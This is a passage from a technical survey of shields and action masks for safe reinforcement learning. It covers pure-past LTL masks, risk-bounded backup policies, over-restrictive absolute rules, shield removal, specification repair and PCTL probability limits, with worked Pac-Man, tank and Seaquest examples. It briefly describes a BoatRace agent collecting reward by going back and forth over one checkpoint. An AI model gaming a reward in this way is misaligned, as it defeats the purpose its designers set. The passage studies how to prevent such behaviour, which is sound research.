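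These figures are worst cases. The valve rule needs only six ordinary states, and an invariant such as G far needs one. For the ghost rule, most of the computation comes from the size of the maze and the number of ghosts. Formula length becomes a problem when a rule combines many conditions about the order and timing of events. A large automaton then slows training as well as synthesis, because the learner has to take the shield's state into account.

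### Conditions that refer only to the past

Varricchione and colleagues avoid the game by having the designer write a separate condition for each action. The agent may take an action only when that action's condition is true. The conditions use *pure-past* LTL, which replaces "next" and "until" with "yesterday" and "since". "Yesterday φ" is true if φ was true one step ago. "φ since ψ" is true if ψ was true at some point and φ has been true at every step after that.

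In the maze, "no dot before the key" becomes the condition that the agent may move onto a dot only if it has already picked up the key. Unlike a formula about the future, this condition is already either true or false when the agent chooses its move.

A past formula also takes little computation to evaluate. To update its truth value, a program needs only the current labels and the previous truth values of the formula's parts. If the conditions for all the actions have 20 parts in total, 20 bits of memory are enough, however long the run. These bits have about a million possible combinations, so the number of states can still grow exponentially with the number of parts, but not doubly exponentially. A learner that takes separate features as input receives only 20 more.

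Varricchione and colleagues prove that the agent can still learn the best policy among those that satisfy the conditions. They tested the method on BoatRace, a 5 × 5 grid in which an agent is supposed to sail clockwise around a track but can collect rewards by going back and forth over one checkpoint. Their mask lets the agent move west, for example, only if the last checkpoint it passed was the southern or eastern one. The agent learned to sail complete laps with the mask, but without it made as many counterclockwise moves as clockwise ones.

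Another theorem in the paper states that masks can express every restriction that a shield can, given the same information. However, the proof translates a finished shield's list of allowed actions into formulas, so it does not show how to find the right conditions without solving the game. These conditions are obvious for "no dot before the key", but for the ghost rule the designer would have to work out independently that an agent on a 16-cell ring may stay where it is at distance 8 but not at distance 7.

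The tank shows how difficult this can be. The published mask includes the limits of 93 and 4 litres, which the shield algorithm derives automatically. It allows "open" only if the level is at most 93 litres, and it allows the controller to close an open valve only after three seconds. Suppose the controller opens the valve at 93 litres and the level rises to 95 during the next second. The mask then forbids "open" because the level is too high and "close" because the valve has been open for only one second. No action is left, although the method assumes there is always at least one. The limits of 93 and 4 should apply only when the controller switches the valve. Once it has kept a setting for three seconds, it can safely keep it for another second if the level is at most 97 litres with the valve open, or at least 2 litres with the valve closed. During the first three seconds it has no choice,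 so no limit should apply.

Pure-past conditions are therefore most useful when a rule translates directly into conditions on individual actions, or when no abstraction is available. A shield is more useful when the danger lies several moves ahead, as with ghosts and dead ends.

### Rules with memory in an unknown environment

A more recent approach keeps the automaton but gives up the absolute guarantee. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines the automaton for a rule with the MDP itself rather than with an abstraction of it. In the enlarged MDP, even a rule that depends on history is an invariant that the agent never enters a state marked "unsafe".

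The system trains one policy to maximize reward and a backup policy only to minimize the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. When the first policy proposes an action, the system estimates the risk of taking it and following the backup from then on. If the risk is below a threshold for that step, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it takes the backup's action. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that if the risk estimates are exact and the thresholds for all steps add up to at most ε, the probability of ever breaking the rule is at most ε, provided the backup is safe enough from the start. With ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, for example, each step could have a threshold of 0.0001. The designer can make ε as small as desired, but not zero.

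The reliability of the risk estimates depends on what information the system has. In *exact* mode it has all the transition probabilities, and the guarantee holds from the first step of training. In *model-based* mode it estimates the probabilities by counting what happens, and the guarantee requires enough visits to every combination of state and action. For a ten-step lookahead and a permitted error of 0.001, the theory requires about 100 million visits per combination, multiplied by the number of states and some smaller factors. In *model-free* mode the system learns the risks directly, and the proof covers only what happens in the long run. Neither of the last two modes guarantees that the agent will keep the rule while it is still gathering experience.

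In a small Pac-Man game, Goodall and Belardinelli required a safety probability of at least 0.99. The results are averages over the last 100 episodes of training.

| Method | Probability of keeping the rule | Return |
|---|---|---|
| exact | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| model-based | 0.984 | 0.063 |
| model-free | 0.894 | 0.912 |
| ordinary Q-learning | 0.396 | 0.989 |

When given the true probabilities, the agent met the safety target and earned as much reward as the unprotected learner. The model-based version nearly met the safety target but earned almost no reward. The model-free version earned most of the reward but broke the rule in about one game in ten.

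Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the learned modes match the required probability in almost all cases, with deviations mainly in larger state spaces. In their tables, however, each learned mode on average reached its target in five of the nine tasks. All the failures occurred in tasks with a target of 0.99, and some were narrow and within the margin of error. One task uses a rule whose automaton has 22 states, so the learner has 22 times as many states to explore. In that task, the model-free version kept the rule with probability 0.978 and the model-based version with probability 0.967.

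They also combined the method with DreamerV3, a system that learns to predict a game from its screen images. In Seaquest, the agent had to return to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The combined system violated this rule about one-seventh as often as DreamerV3 alone and had a slightly higher average score, although the scores varied widely between runs. The theorem does not cover this experiment, even if the learned model is accurate, because the risk threshold was 0.01 at every step and an episode could last 27,000 steps. The thresholds could therefore add up to 270, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

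## When an absolute rule forbids more than its purpose requires

The rule "never within six steps of a ghost" is meant to keep ghosts from catching the agent, but it also forbids many states in which nothing bad has happened, such as a ghost being five steps away. On the 16-cell ring, the rule left the agent only one action per turn. Jansen and colleagues describe this as a general problem with absolute shields. Such tight restrictions limit the agent's exploration and its understanding of the environment, and there may be no policy that satisfies them.

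The argument has three premises:

1. The rule applies in every state and throughout training.
2. To enforce it, a shield removes every action after which it cannot exclude a violation.
3. Some of the removed actions lead to reward or to useful information.

If all three are true, the agent may never find the best policy that is in fact harmless.

### How far the premises hold

G far applies in every state and throughout training, at least under the definition of safe learning that Alshiekh and colleagues use, but the designer can narrow its scope. The formula G (dangerous → far), for example, requires far only in dangerous states. The designer can also shield only part of the environment. In a warehouse simulation by Jansen and colleagues, the shield controls a forklift only at the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic is heaviest, and covering more than eight crossings made little further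 difference. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) switch the shield off after early training.

The premise about removed actions is true of any shield computed from a safety game. In their overview *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, several of whom helped develop the method, concede that the method "may be overly conservative" because it treats unlikely events the same as likely ones.

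Whether the forbidden actions would have earned more reward depends on the environment. In one demonstration by Koenighofer and colleagues, a drone delivers packages near a second drone that is modeled as trying to hit it. The shielded learner never crashed and learned the task in a fraction of the time. The learner without a shield eventually earned a similar reward, so the restrictions did not lower the final reward. In another demonstration, wind pushes the drone off course with a probability of 5%. A shield that allowed no risk of hitting a building within 20 steps sent the drone on the longest route, all the way around a building. The drone's final reward was lower than under shields that allowed a small risk.

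The conclusion depends on what "harmless" means. If a harmless policy is one that follows the rule, the conclusion is false, because a learner that converges without a shield also converges with a fixed shield, to the best policy the shield allows. If it is one under which no ghost ever catches the agent, the rule may forbid better harmless policies. The argument therefore works only if the rule forbids some policies that its purpose allows. The wind demonstration doesn't show this, because the shorter routes it blocked could end in a crash. That risk was small, but a designer who objects to the shield has to argue that it was worth taking.

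### An open grid of nine by seven cells

The smallest Pac-Man maze in the experiments of Jansen and colleagues has 9 × 7 cells and one ghost. Suppose a grid of that size has no walls, the ghost and the agent take turns, and each may move one cell or stay. In unlimited space, the rule "never within six steps of a ghost" forbids 85 cells, but this grid has only 63. The number of cells left for the agent depends on where the ghost is.

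| Ghost's position | Cells at least seven steps away |
|---|---|
| corner | 35 |
| middle of a short side | 26 |
| middle of a long side | 20 |
| centre | 4 (the corners) |

A hostile ghost can force the agent to break the rule within eight moves, whatever the agent does. The ghost can reach the centre in at most seven moves. By then the agent has either broken the rule or is standing in a corner, seven steps away, and the ghost's next step towards it reduces the distance to six. Checking the distance only after the agent has responded makes no difference, because every step out of a corner brings the agent closer to the ghost. A ghost that moves at random will also eventually come within six steps of the agent if the game never ends.

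Even "never within one step" is impossible to obey against a hostile ghost on an open rectangular grid of any finite size. The ghost always closes the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps, so the agent must step away every time to keep its distance. Once both gaps are above zero, only two directions lead away from the ghost, both towards the same corner. When the agent runs out of room, the ghost gets one step closer, and this repeats until the two are next to each other.

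The agent can, however, satisfy "never caught" if it starts at least two cells from the ghost and the ghost moves first. The agent picks a two-by-two block that contains its own cell and extends towards the ghost. After each ghost move, it finds the cell of the block nearest to the ghost and moves to the diagonally opposite cell, or stays there. The nearest cell shifts by at most one step at a time, so the agent can always reach the opposite cell in one move, and the ghost can never step onto the agent's cell.

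On this grid, the shield for "never caught" only blocks actions that leave the agent within one step of the ghost, because every position at least two cells away is safe when the ghost moves next. The threshold of two in the CodeMaxx course project is therefore exactly right for an open grid with one ghost. With this shield the agent can roam the whole grid, though a hostile ghost can stand on the last dot forever.

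So the agent can achieve the rule's purpose on this grid, but it can't maintain any buffer. This depends on the grid's layout as well as its size. If walls filled the interior and left only the border, the agent and the ghost would move on a ring of 28 cells. The agent could then follow the six-step rule, which needs a ring of only 16 cells when distance is measured along the ring.

When no shield exists, the synthesis algorithm reports this before training begins, and Koenighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the safety requirements if possible. The algorithm gives no warning, however, when a shield exists but keeps the agent out of the useful part of the maze, such as the dead end off the 16-cell ring.

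### Four causes of over-restriction

A shield can forbid too much for several reasons, and these need different remedies. Changing one part of the problem at a time helps to tell the reasons apart.

| Cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| a buffer wider than the danger | shrink the buffer and keep the model | forbid the harm itself |
| worst-case assumptions about the ghosts | keep the rule and rule out the ghosts' unlikely moves | tolerate a stated risk |
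| an inaccurate model | compare the model's moves with the real ones | correct the model |
| a rule that blocks the task | let the ghosts stand still | change the rule or the task |

A shield already calculates how much room the agent needs to escape, as it does for the car heading for a cliff, so a buffer added for that purpose counts the same margin twice. A buffer makes more sense as protection against errors in the sensors or the model. If a sensor can misplace a ghost by one cell, a one-cell buffer covers the error, and a six-cell buffer is justified only if the error can be larger.

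Under worst-case assumptions, even "never caught", a rule with no buffer, can be impossible to guarantee. Two hostile ghosts can always catch the agent on an open grid. One ghost gets into the agent's column and the other into its row, and each then follows the agent's sideways moves to stay in line. At least one ghost gains on the agent unless it runs towards one particular corner, where it is trapped. The rule is therefore unrealizable with two ghosts, so no shield for it exists. Ghosts that move independently might take a very long time to trap the agent by accident, but a safety game doesn't account for this because it has no probabilities.

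An inaccurate model may include moves that the ghosts never make. An example is the abstraction of the 16-cell ring that lets a one-way ghost turn around. The designer can delete these impossible moves without making the agent less safe, but deleting moves that are merely rare adds risk.

A rule can also conflict with the task whatever the ghosts do, and a more accurate model would not remove the conflict. If the agent has to collect a dot from each of the 63 cells, a ghost standing still in a corner puts 28 of them out of reach under the six-step rule. One standing still in the centre puts 59 out of reach, and the agent cannot walk between any of the remaining four.

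Jansen and colleagues propose weakening a probabilistic shield whenever the agent's progress stalls and restoring it once progress resumes. This can get the agent moving again, but it doesn't identify why the agent stalled. Weakening the shield therefore adds risk even when correcting the model would have allowed the same actions without that risk.

### What the agent cannot learn from a distance

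A shield also affects what the agent learns. Q-learning, a standard method, stores an estimate of the return for every action in every state. After each move, it shifts the estimate for that move towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. It never updates the estimate for an action that the shield always blocks, so that estimate keeps its initial value, often zero.

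The value stored for a blocked action need not matter while the shield stays in place, because the agent cannot choose that action. It matters when the designer removes or loosens the shield. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the discount factor is 0.8, and the agent has nothing left to collect in the area it knows. Walking around there has a value of −1 − 0.8 − 0.64 − …, or −5. The untried action still has the zero that the designer entered in the table at the start, so the agent takes it at once, even if it leads straight to a ghost. If the known area is worth +3 instead, the agent tries the action only during random exploration, even if it leads to a large reward.

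The zeros can also distort the values of permitted actions. If the update uses the highest value among all next actions, including blocked ones, that value is zero, and the estimated value of walking around becomes −1 instead of −5. The update therefore has to exclude blocked actions.

Learners that generalise from features have a similar problem. The Pac-Man agent of Jansen and colleagues uses three features: the distance to the closest dot, whether a collision is imminent, and whether a ghost is one step away. In the usual linear version of Q-learning, each feature has a weight that changes only when the feature is not zero. Under a shield for the six-step rule, both ghost features would always be zero, so their weights would never change. If these weights started at zero, an agent released from the shield would value a dot beside a ghost as highly as a dot with no ghost nearby.

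The designer may also lack data on how ghosts behave at close range. Jansen and colleagues model ghosts by counting how often a ghost makes each move when the agent is in a given zone, such as near or far, and dividing by the total for that zone. If the agent always stays far away, there are no observations for the near zone, so these frequencies can't be calculated. The researchers avoid this by observing the ghosts in separate small mazes before computing the shield.

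In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) study shields that adapt during training as the agent gathers data about unknown transition probabilities. They warn that an overly conservative shield may, in the extreme, prevent exploration altogether, so that the agent never collects the data needed to correct the shield and learn a good policy. In their example, the estimated probability that an action leads to an unsafe state is between 10% and 30%, and the designer accepts at most 20%. A cautious shield assumes 30% and blocks the action.

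By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, estimating a probability to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 185 trials. Narrowing the interval takes more trials, but a blocked action gets none. Brorholt and colleagues estimate the probabilities separately for each action in each state, so trials of other actions or in other states do not help. An optimistic shield assumes the probability is 10% and allows the action, which produces the missing data. But if the true probability is 25%, the agent exceeds the limit while collecting that data.

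An absolute rule would still forbid the action after more data, because no number of observations can show that a ghost never turns around. Observations alone can only add moves to an abstraction of the ghost's behavior. To remove a move safely, the designer needs another source of knowledge, such as the ghost's program.

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which caution during learning keeps an agent from finding a policy that the constraint permits. An agent in a grid world can reach its goal by a short path, where an occasional guard causes a very high cost, or by a long path with a fixed cost below the limit. When the guard appeared rarely enough, a risk-averse learner took neither path and never reached the goal. They attribute this to conservative exploration and an overestimate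 of the long path's cost. A version that explored more optimistically found the long path. Neither learner used a shield, so the experiment supports only the general point about caution and missing information. A shield computed from a correct model would not have overestimated the long path's cost.

### The case for strict shields

The theorem on minimal interference shows that a shield interferes minimally relative to its rule and model, but not relative to the rule's purpose. On the 16-cell ring, the shield for the six-step rule interferes as little as that rule allows, but still far more than the shield for "never caught". The theorem rules out careless synthesis as a cause of over-restriction, but none of the four causes above.

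Shields also often speed up learning. In the Obstacle task, Carr and colleagues found that an agent moving at random crashed after an average of about 12 steps. With a shield it could not crash, and it reached the goal after an average of about 47 steps. A learner that earns a positive reward only at the goal therefore gets useful feedback in many more episodes. In the Evade task, a shield raised a random agent's chance of reaching the goal from about 1% to 8%, but it barely improved the trained agent because the shield rarely blocked anything and the collisions it prevented were improbable.

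These results only partly answer the over-restriction argument. An agent can quickly learn the best policy its shield allows and still miss a better policy that the shield forbids. Koenighofer and colleagues add that shields can also slow learning, since experience of unsafe states may help an agent generalise. The shields of Carr and colleagues also keep the agent out of states from which it could not reach its goal. This design kept the task achievable, so the experiments do not test rules that prevent the agent from completing it.

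Agents can also be overly cautious without a shield. In the task Avoid, an unshielded agent settled in a corner that a moving robot could not reach and never went towards the goal. Its average reward was −100, while the best possible was 991.

The strongest justification for an absolute rule is that a single violation may be unacceptable. Koenighofer and colleagues note that absolute guarantees can be essential in some safety-critical applications. A designer who cannot accept even one collision with a person will accept a slower robot and the lost reward. This justifies an absolute ban on collisions, but not automatically on coming within six steps of a person, since one such approach may be acceptable. The six-step buffer needs its own justification, for example that the model may underestimate how fast a person can move.

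### Switching the shield off

A shield that is useful early in training but too strict later can be removed. Carr and colleagues tested this in six grid tasks where the agent cannot observe the full state. Their system tracks every state consistent with the agent's observations so far, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe in all of them.

They tried five deep learning methods and report the violations for one of them, REINFORCE, over 5,000 training episodes. In two conditions, they kept the shield fully active for the first 1,000 episodes and then removed it, either suddenly or gradually, by applying it with a probability that fell from one to zero. An episode can contain at most one violation, and the numbers are averages over the six tasks.

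| Condition | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Training with a shield and then suddenly removing it helped less than it appears from the totals. All 1,867 violations happened in the 4,000 episodes without the shield, a rate of about 47%, compared with 63% for the agent that never had one. Carr and colleagues explain that the agent had come to rely on the shield. It remembered some good decisions but still had to learn to avoid the unsafe actions that the shield had blocked.

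Removing the shield gradually gives the agent a few unprotected steps at a time, so it can learn from the resulting penalties while the shield still prevents most violations. This remaining protection partly accounts for the figure of 27 violations during learning. The five violations afterwards are better evidence that the agent had learned to behave safely on its own, if the shield was completely gone by then. Violations did not stop entirely, and Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield in cases where entering some of the forbidden states would be "unfortunate but not safety-critical".

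The experiment provides less evidence about whether removing the shield undoes over-restriction. After gradual removal, the agent's reward matched that of an agent that kept its shield, but there is no sign that it found better policies that the shield had ruled out. Carr and colleagues describe such agents as learning to mimic the shield, so an agent trained with an overly strict shield may remain unnecessarily cautious without it.

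### Repairing the specification

Another option is to change the specification when the environment contradicts it. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) does this during operation. It uses specifications in GR(1), a fragment of LTL with the form "if the environment keeps these assumptions, the system keeps these guarantees". Both the assumptions and the guarantees can contain rules about single steps and goals of the form G F, which the environment or the system must fulfil again and again. A shield for such a specification blocks actions that would make a goal unreachable, but it does not force the agent to pursue the goal.

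A monitor checks whether the environment violates the assumptions. If it does, the system pauses the agent and a learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened. A synthesis tool then checks whether the guarantees are still realizable. If they aren't, the tool produces a strategy the environment could use to break them, and the learning program uses that strategy to weaken the guarantees as little as possible. The system computes a new shield from the result.

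One test case is a pump in a mine. The pump must run in the step after the water is high and must be off in the step after methane appears, since pumping could then cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no action satisfies both guarantees. The repair drops that assumption and requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues had to assume that pumping in methane was the greater danger, because logic alone does not determine which guarantee to weaken.

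The table gives results in the changed environment. All rewards are negative because they count penalties. "Success" is the share of runs that satisfied the repaired guarantees.

| Controller | Reward | Success |
|---|---|---|
| learner without a shield | −672 | 0 |
| learner with a fixed shield that lets any action through when none is legal | −747 | 0 |
| learner with a repaired shield | −765 | 1 |
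| fixed controller computed from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 1 |

The learner with the repaired shield followed the rules at a much lower cost than the fixed controller did. It could choose any permitted action, such as pumping while electricity was cheap.

Adding the goal that high water must eventually subside revealed another hidden assumption. If methane may stay forever, the pump could never run, so the goal is unrealizable. Georgescu and colleagues therefore had to assume that methane repeatedly clears for at least two steps in a row. No finite observation can refute this assumption, so the monitor can only warn that no such window has occurred for a long time.

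The other test case is the submarine game Seaquest. The original model assumes that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step. In the changed game, it uses two units per step once its supply has fallen from 64 to 48, so a full supply lasts 16 + 24 = 40 steps instead of 64. The deepest point is 92 units down and the submarine moves four units per step, so a round trip takes 46 steps. A submarine that has to return with oxygen left can therefore no longer reach the deepest divers. The repair kept the oxygen rule and, according to the published log, deleted two of the goals that required rescuing divers, which is partly why the remaining goals are reachable.

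With the repaired shield, the submarine never ran out of oxygen in the changed game and scored about 59 points on average. Shields based on the original oxygen model failed in almost every episode. Two softer methods, which limit expected cost instead of blocking actions, also kept the oxygen rule, but they scored only about 20 points in both the changed game and training. In training, every shielded agent scored above 220.

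Agents with stricter shields did not always score lower either. The highest training score, about 377, went to an agent whose shield considered only the oxygen level. Because it ignores depth, that shield has to send a submarine near the surface up earlier than necessary. The agent whose shield considered both oxygen and depth scored about 224.

Repair addresses only some of the causes of over-restriction. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired assumptions allow everything the original ones allowed, so repair can only add to what the environment can do in the model. This helps when the original model was too optimistic, as in both test cases, but it cannot correct a model that includes moves the ghosts never make. It also would not shrink an unnecessary buffer as long as the guarantees remain realizable, because the procedure weakens a guarantee only when it has to.

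## Rules that tolerate a stated risk

A safety game ignores how likely each of the ghosts' moves is. A designer who knows roughly how often the ghosts make each move can instead limit the probability of a violation. Such a limit means little without a stated time period.

### Writing the limit in PCTL

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is built like CTL, but in place of A and E it has an operator P with a bound on probability. The rule "with probability at least 0.99, stay far for the next ten steps" becomes

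P≥0.99 [ G≤10 far ].

G≤10 covers the present state and the ten that follow. An equivalent formula is P≤0.01 [ F≤10 ¬far ], which means that the chance of a ghost coming within six steps of the agent during that time is at most 1%.

Suppose a ghost comes within range with probability 0.001 at each step, whatever has happened before. The agent then stays far for ten steps with probability 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.9900, which is just enough to satisfy the formula. If the designer changes ten steps to eleven, the probability falls to 0.9891 and the formula is false.

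With a probability bound of 1, PCTL is close to CTL. In a finite model, P≥1 [ G far ] is equivalent to AG far, but for "eventually" the probabilistic version is weaker. For example, an agent that leaves through the exit with probability one half at each step satisfies P≥1 [ F exit ] but not AF exit.

In an MDP these probabilities depend on the policy, so a model checker computes the highest or lowest value over all policies. A shield needs the highest probability of staying safe, since this tells it whether the agent still has a good way to continue. Write vₖ(s) for the highest probability of staying far for k more steps from state s. If "far" is false in s, then vₖ(s) = 0 for every k. Otherwise v₀(s) = 1, and

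vₖ(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Ten passes over the states give the ten-step values.

PCTL requires a P in front of every temporal operator, just as CTL requires a quantifier. The retreat rule has nested operators, so it doesn't fit inside a single P. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead uses P≥λ(φ), where φ can be any LTL safety formula. A designer can then require the agent to follow the whole retreat rule with probability at least 0.99.

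### One percent of what?

If each decision carries a 1% risk of a violation, an agent that makes 300 decisions has about a 95% chance of at least one violation (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

| Risk per decision | 10 decisions | 100 decisions | 300 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 95.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

To hold the total over 300 decisions to 1%, the designer can allow only about 0.0034% per decision, or one violation in 30,000.

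A limit of 1% per ten steps is stricter than 1% per decision, but the risk still adds up over a game. A game of 300 steps has thirty ten-step periods, so even if the limit holds in every state where the agent is far from the ghosts, the chance of a violation can be as high as 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%.

The formula for this condition needs care. AG P≥0.99 [ G≤10 far ] looks right, but it is equivalent to the absolute rule AG far. If the agent could ever reach a state that is not far, the probability of staying far from there would be zero, because G≤10 includes the present, and the formula would fail. The designer has to restrict the requirement to states where the agent is still far:

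AG (far → P≥0.99 [ G≤10 far ]).

A longer horizon would control more of the total risk, but Jansen and colleagues note that in their examples the probability of an eventual violation is often one. Without a horizon, every action would then look equally bad, and a shield that compares actions would have no reason to block any of them. Errors in the estimated behavior of the ghosts also build up over time. For both reasons, the researchers look only ten steps ahead.

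### A limit relative to the safest action

The shield of Jansen and colleagues starts from a model of the ghosts, which contains positions and turns but no dots. For each action in each state, a model checker computes the lowest probability of a catch within ten steps, on the assumption that the agent makes the safest choice at every later step. Call this the action's risk. The shield allows an action if

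δ × its risk ≤ the risk of the safest action,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.2, the agent may take any action that is at most five times as risky as the safest one.

| Risk of the action | 0.2 × risk | At most 0.01? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | yes | allowed |
| 0.04 | 0.008 | yes | allowed |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | no | blocked |

A larger δ makes the shield stricter. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The safest action always passes the test, so the agent always has a move. Because the shield looks up the risks in a table, the designer can change δ during play without recomputing anything.

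When the safest action carries no risk, the right-hand side of the comparison is zero, so any positive δ blocks every action with any risk, even one in a million. On the 16-cell ring with the rule "never caught", the agent can always choose a riskless action, so the δ-shield blocks exactly what an absolute shield would. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) confirms this in experiments. All four test models had a policy without risk, and the δ-shield allowed no risky choice, whatever the value of δ.

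In a dangerous state, by contrast, the shield can allow every action. This happens if the safest action has a risk of 0.2 and δ is also 0.2, and even an action that leads to certain capture is then allowed. Jansen and colleagues let δ vary from state to state and point out that the shield can allow only the safest action in a critical situation, but the designer has to set this up.

A fixed limit behaves more predictably at both low and high risk. The shields of Brorholt and colleagues allow an action if its risk over a set number of steps is at most θ. If no action meets this limit, they allow actions whose risk is within κ of the lowest. The next table shows the highest risk each rule permits, using θ = 0.05 and κ = 0.03 as examples.

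| Risk of the safest action | δ-shield, δ = 0.2 | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.23 |

Neither rule limits the total risk, because both assess an action as though the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards. Jansen and colleagues concede that a sequence of bad choices may lead to a violation with high probability. They also describe a stricter test, which assumes the agent will make the worst choices afterwards and allows only actions whose risk is below a fixed limit. This test would guarantee a limit on the total risk, but it might leave the agent with no allowed action or restrict it too much.

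### Pac-Man with a probabilistic shield

Jansen and colleagues trained Pac-Man agents with and without the shield in four mazes. The results cover the 300 training episodes, so they measure how the agents performed while learning.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
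| 17 × 6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the smallest maze, the learner almost always lost without the shield and usually won with it. A game ends only when the agent has eaten every dot or a ghost has caught it, so a ghost still caught the shielded agent in 16% of games. That is a large share for a safety method, and the paper doesn't explain it. The ten-step horizon, errors in the ghost model and the way the shield weakens itself when the agent stops making progress may all contribute. Neither version of the paper states the value of δ.

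With four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, but the shield still raised its average score. Since the agent loses 500 points when caught and earns 10 per dot, an average of 339.9 points means the shielded agent ate at least 84 dots per game on average before a ghost caught it. The unshielded agent ate at least 37. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step horizon is too short for the shield to keep several ghosts from encircling the agent.

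Another simplification, which saves time but may make encirclement worse, is to compute the risk from each ghost separately and combine the results as if the dangers were independent. If a ghost approaches from each end of a corridor, the agent could escape either one alone by running the other way, so each separate risk is zero. The combined risk is then also zero, although the agent is trapped. Even with this simplification, the shield for the largest maze took about five and a half hours to compute on a single processor core, compared with ten minutes for the smallest.

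The shield also helped in the warehouse simulation. The forklift completed 16% of its training runs without a shield, 31% with a shield at two crossings, 59% at four and 71% at eight. All these comparisons stop after 300 episodes, so they show that shielded agents learn faster but not whether an unshielded agent would catch up.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) is a later version of this work. It has the same definition of the shield and all the Pac-Man figures. The introduction omits the earlier remark that absolute restrictions limit an agent's exploration and understanding, but keeps the warning that shielding in general can lead to suboptimal policies. It also adds that there is no single most permissive policy for probabilistic guarantees. Heck and colleagues later proved a similar observation as a theorem.

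### A safety margin that shrinks with experience

Jansen and colleagues need to know the ghosts' behavior before training starts. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, start with a rough belief about how the agent's actions work and loosen the restrictions as that belief improves. Their agent can also read the labels of states within a fixed distance. They use the term *safe padding* for the set of moves that the agent currently considers safe to try.

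The method combines two learners. The optimistic learner uses Q-learning to find the policy most likely to satisfy the LTL formula for the task. The pessimistic learner estimates each action's probability of causing a violation within H steps, assuming that the agent will make the worst possible moves afterwards. Jansen and colleagues do not make this assumption. The pessimistic learner then removes every action whose estimate reaches a critical probability and ranks the others from safest to riskiest.

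On the first visit to a state, the agent can take only the safest of these actions. With more visits, the pessimistic learner adds the next safest, and so on. Suppose the critical probability is 0.1 and the three actions again have risks of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.20. The agent starts with the first action, later gains the second, and gains the third only if its estimated risk falls. Meanwhile, H shrinks from the agent's range of vision to a single step. The agent picks the available action with the best expected return after a deduction for risk.

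This works like a distance rule whose radius shrinks. In one experiment the agent could see two steps ahead and initially assumed that its moves always succeed. Leaving aside cells beyond its view, its initial risk estimate is 1 for any move ending within two steps of an unsafe cell and 0 for any other move. It therefore starts with "never within two steps of an unsafe cell", which becomes "never within one step" in familiar places and then softens as the agent learns the true probabilities.

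That experiment used a slippery 20 × 20 grid in which 15% of moves did not go as intended, and the agent had to cross a bridge between unsafe cells. The Pac-Man experiment used the two-food task described earlier, with four ghosts.

| Task | Learning episodes | Failures without padding | Failures with padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid | 500 | 36.48% | 0% |
| Pac-Man | 20,000 | 52.69% | 10.77% |

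The Pac-Man figures correspond to about 10,500 catches without padding and 2,150 with it. However, the padded agent took longer paths to win because it avoided ghosts from the start. In the slippery grid, padding also made learning faster, and the agent converged in 170 episodes instead of 500.

Both experiments warrant caution. Hasanbeig and colleagues chose a critical probability of 0.82 to suit the grid, and they recommend a conservative setting when the environment is unknown. Their text and table for the Pac-Man experiment cannot describe the same training run, because they write that the agent without padding needed 80,000 episodes for its first win, but the table shows it winning 47.31% of 20,000 episodes.

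In the long run, Q-learning is still guaranteed to converge, and the padding is guaranteed to block only actions whose risk exceeds the critical probability. Blocking them can still change the final policy if the best route is risky. During learning, the agent relies on estimates that may be wrong, so there is no proven limit on the number of violations.

### Why a shield cannot see the total risk

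In May 2026, Heck and colleagues examined what a shield would need to limit the probability of a violation over a whole run. One of their examples can be pictured as three rooms in a row. In each of the first two rooms, the agent can take either a shortcut with a 10% chance of being caught or a safe detour. The third room carries a 10% risk whatever the agent does. If the designer accepts a total risk of 20%, the agent can take one shortcut, which brings the total to 19%, but not two, which would bring it to 27.1%.

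A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows both shortcuts, because in each of the first two rooms the shortcut's risk of 0.19 is less than twice the detour's risk of 0.10. The shield has no record of the first shortcut when it evaluates the second, and it would need a record of the agent's earlier actions to enforce the limit.

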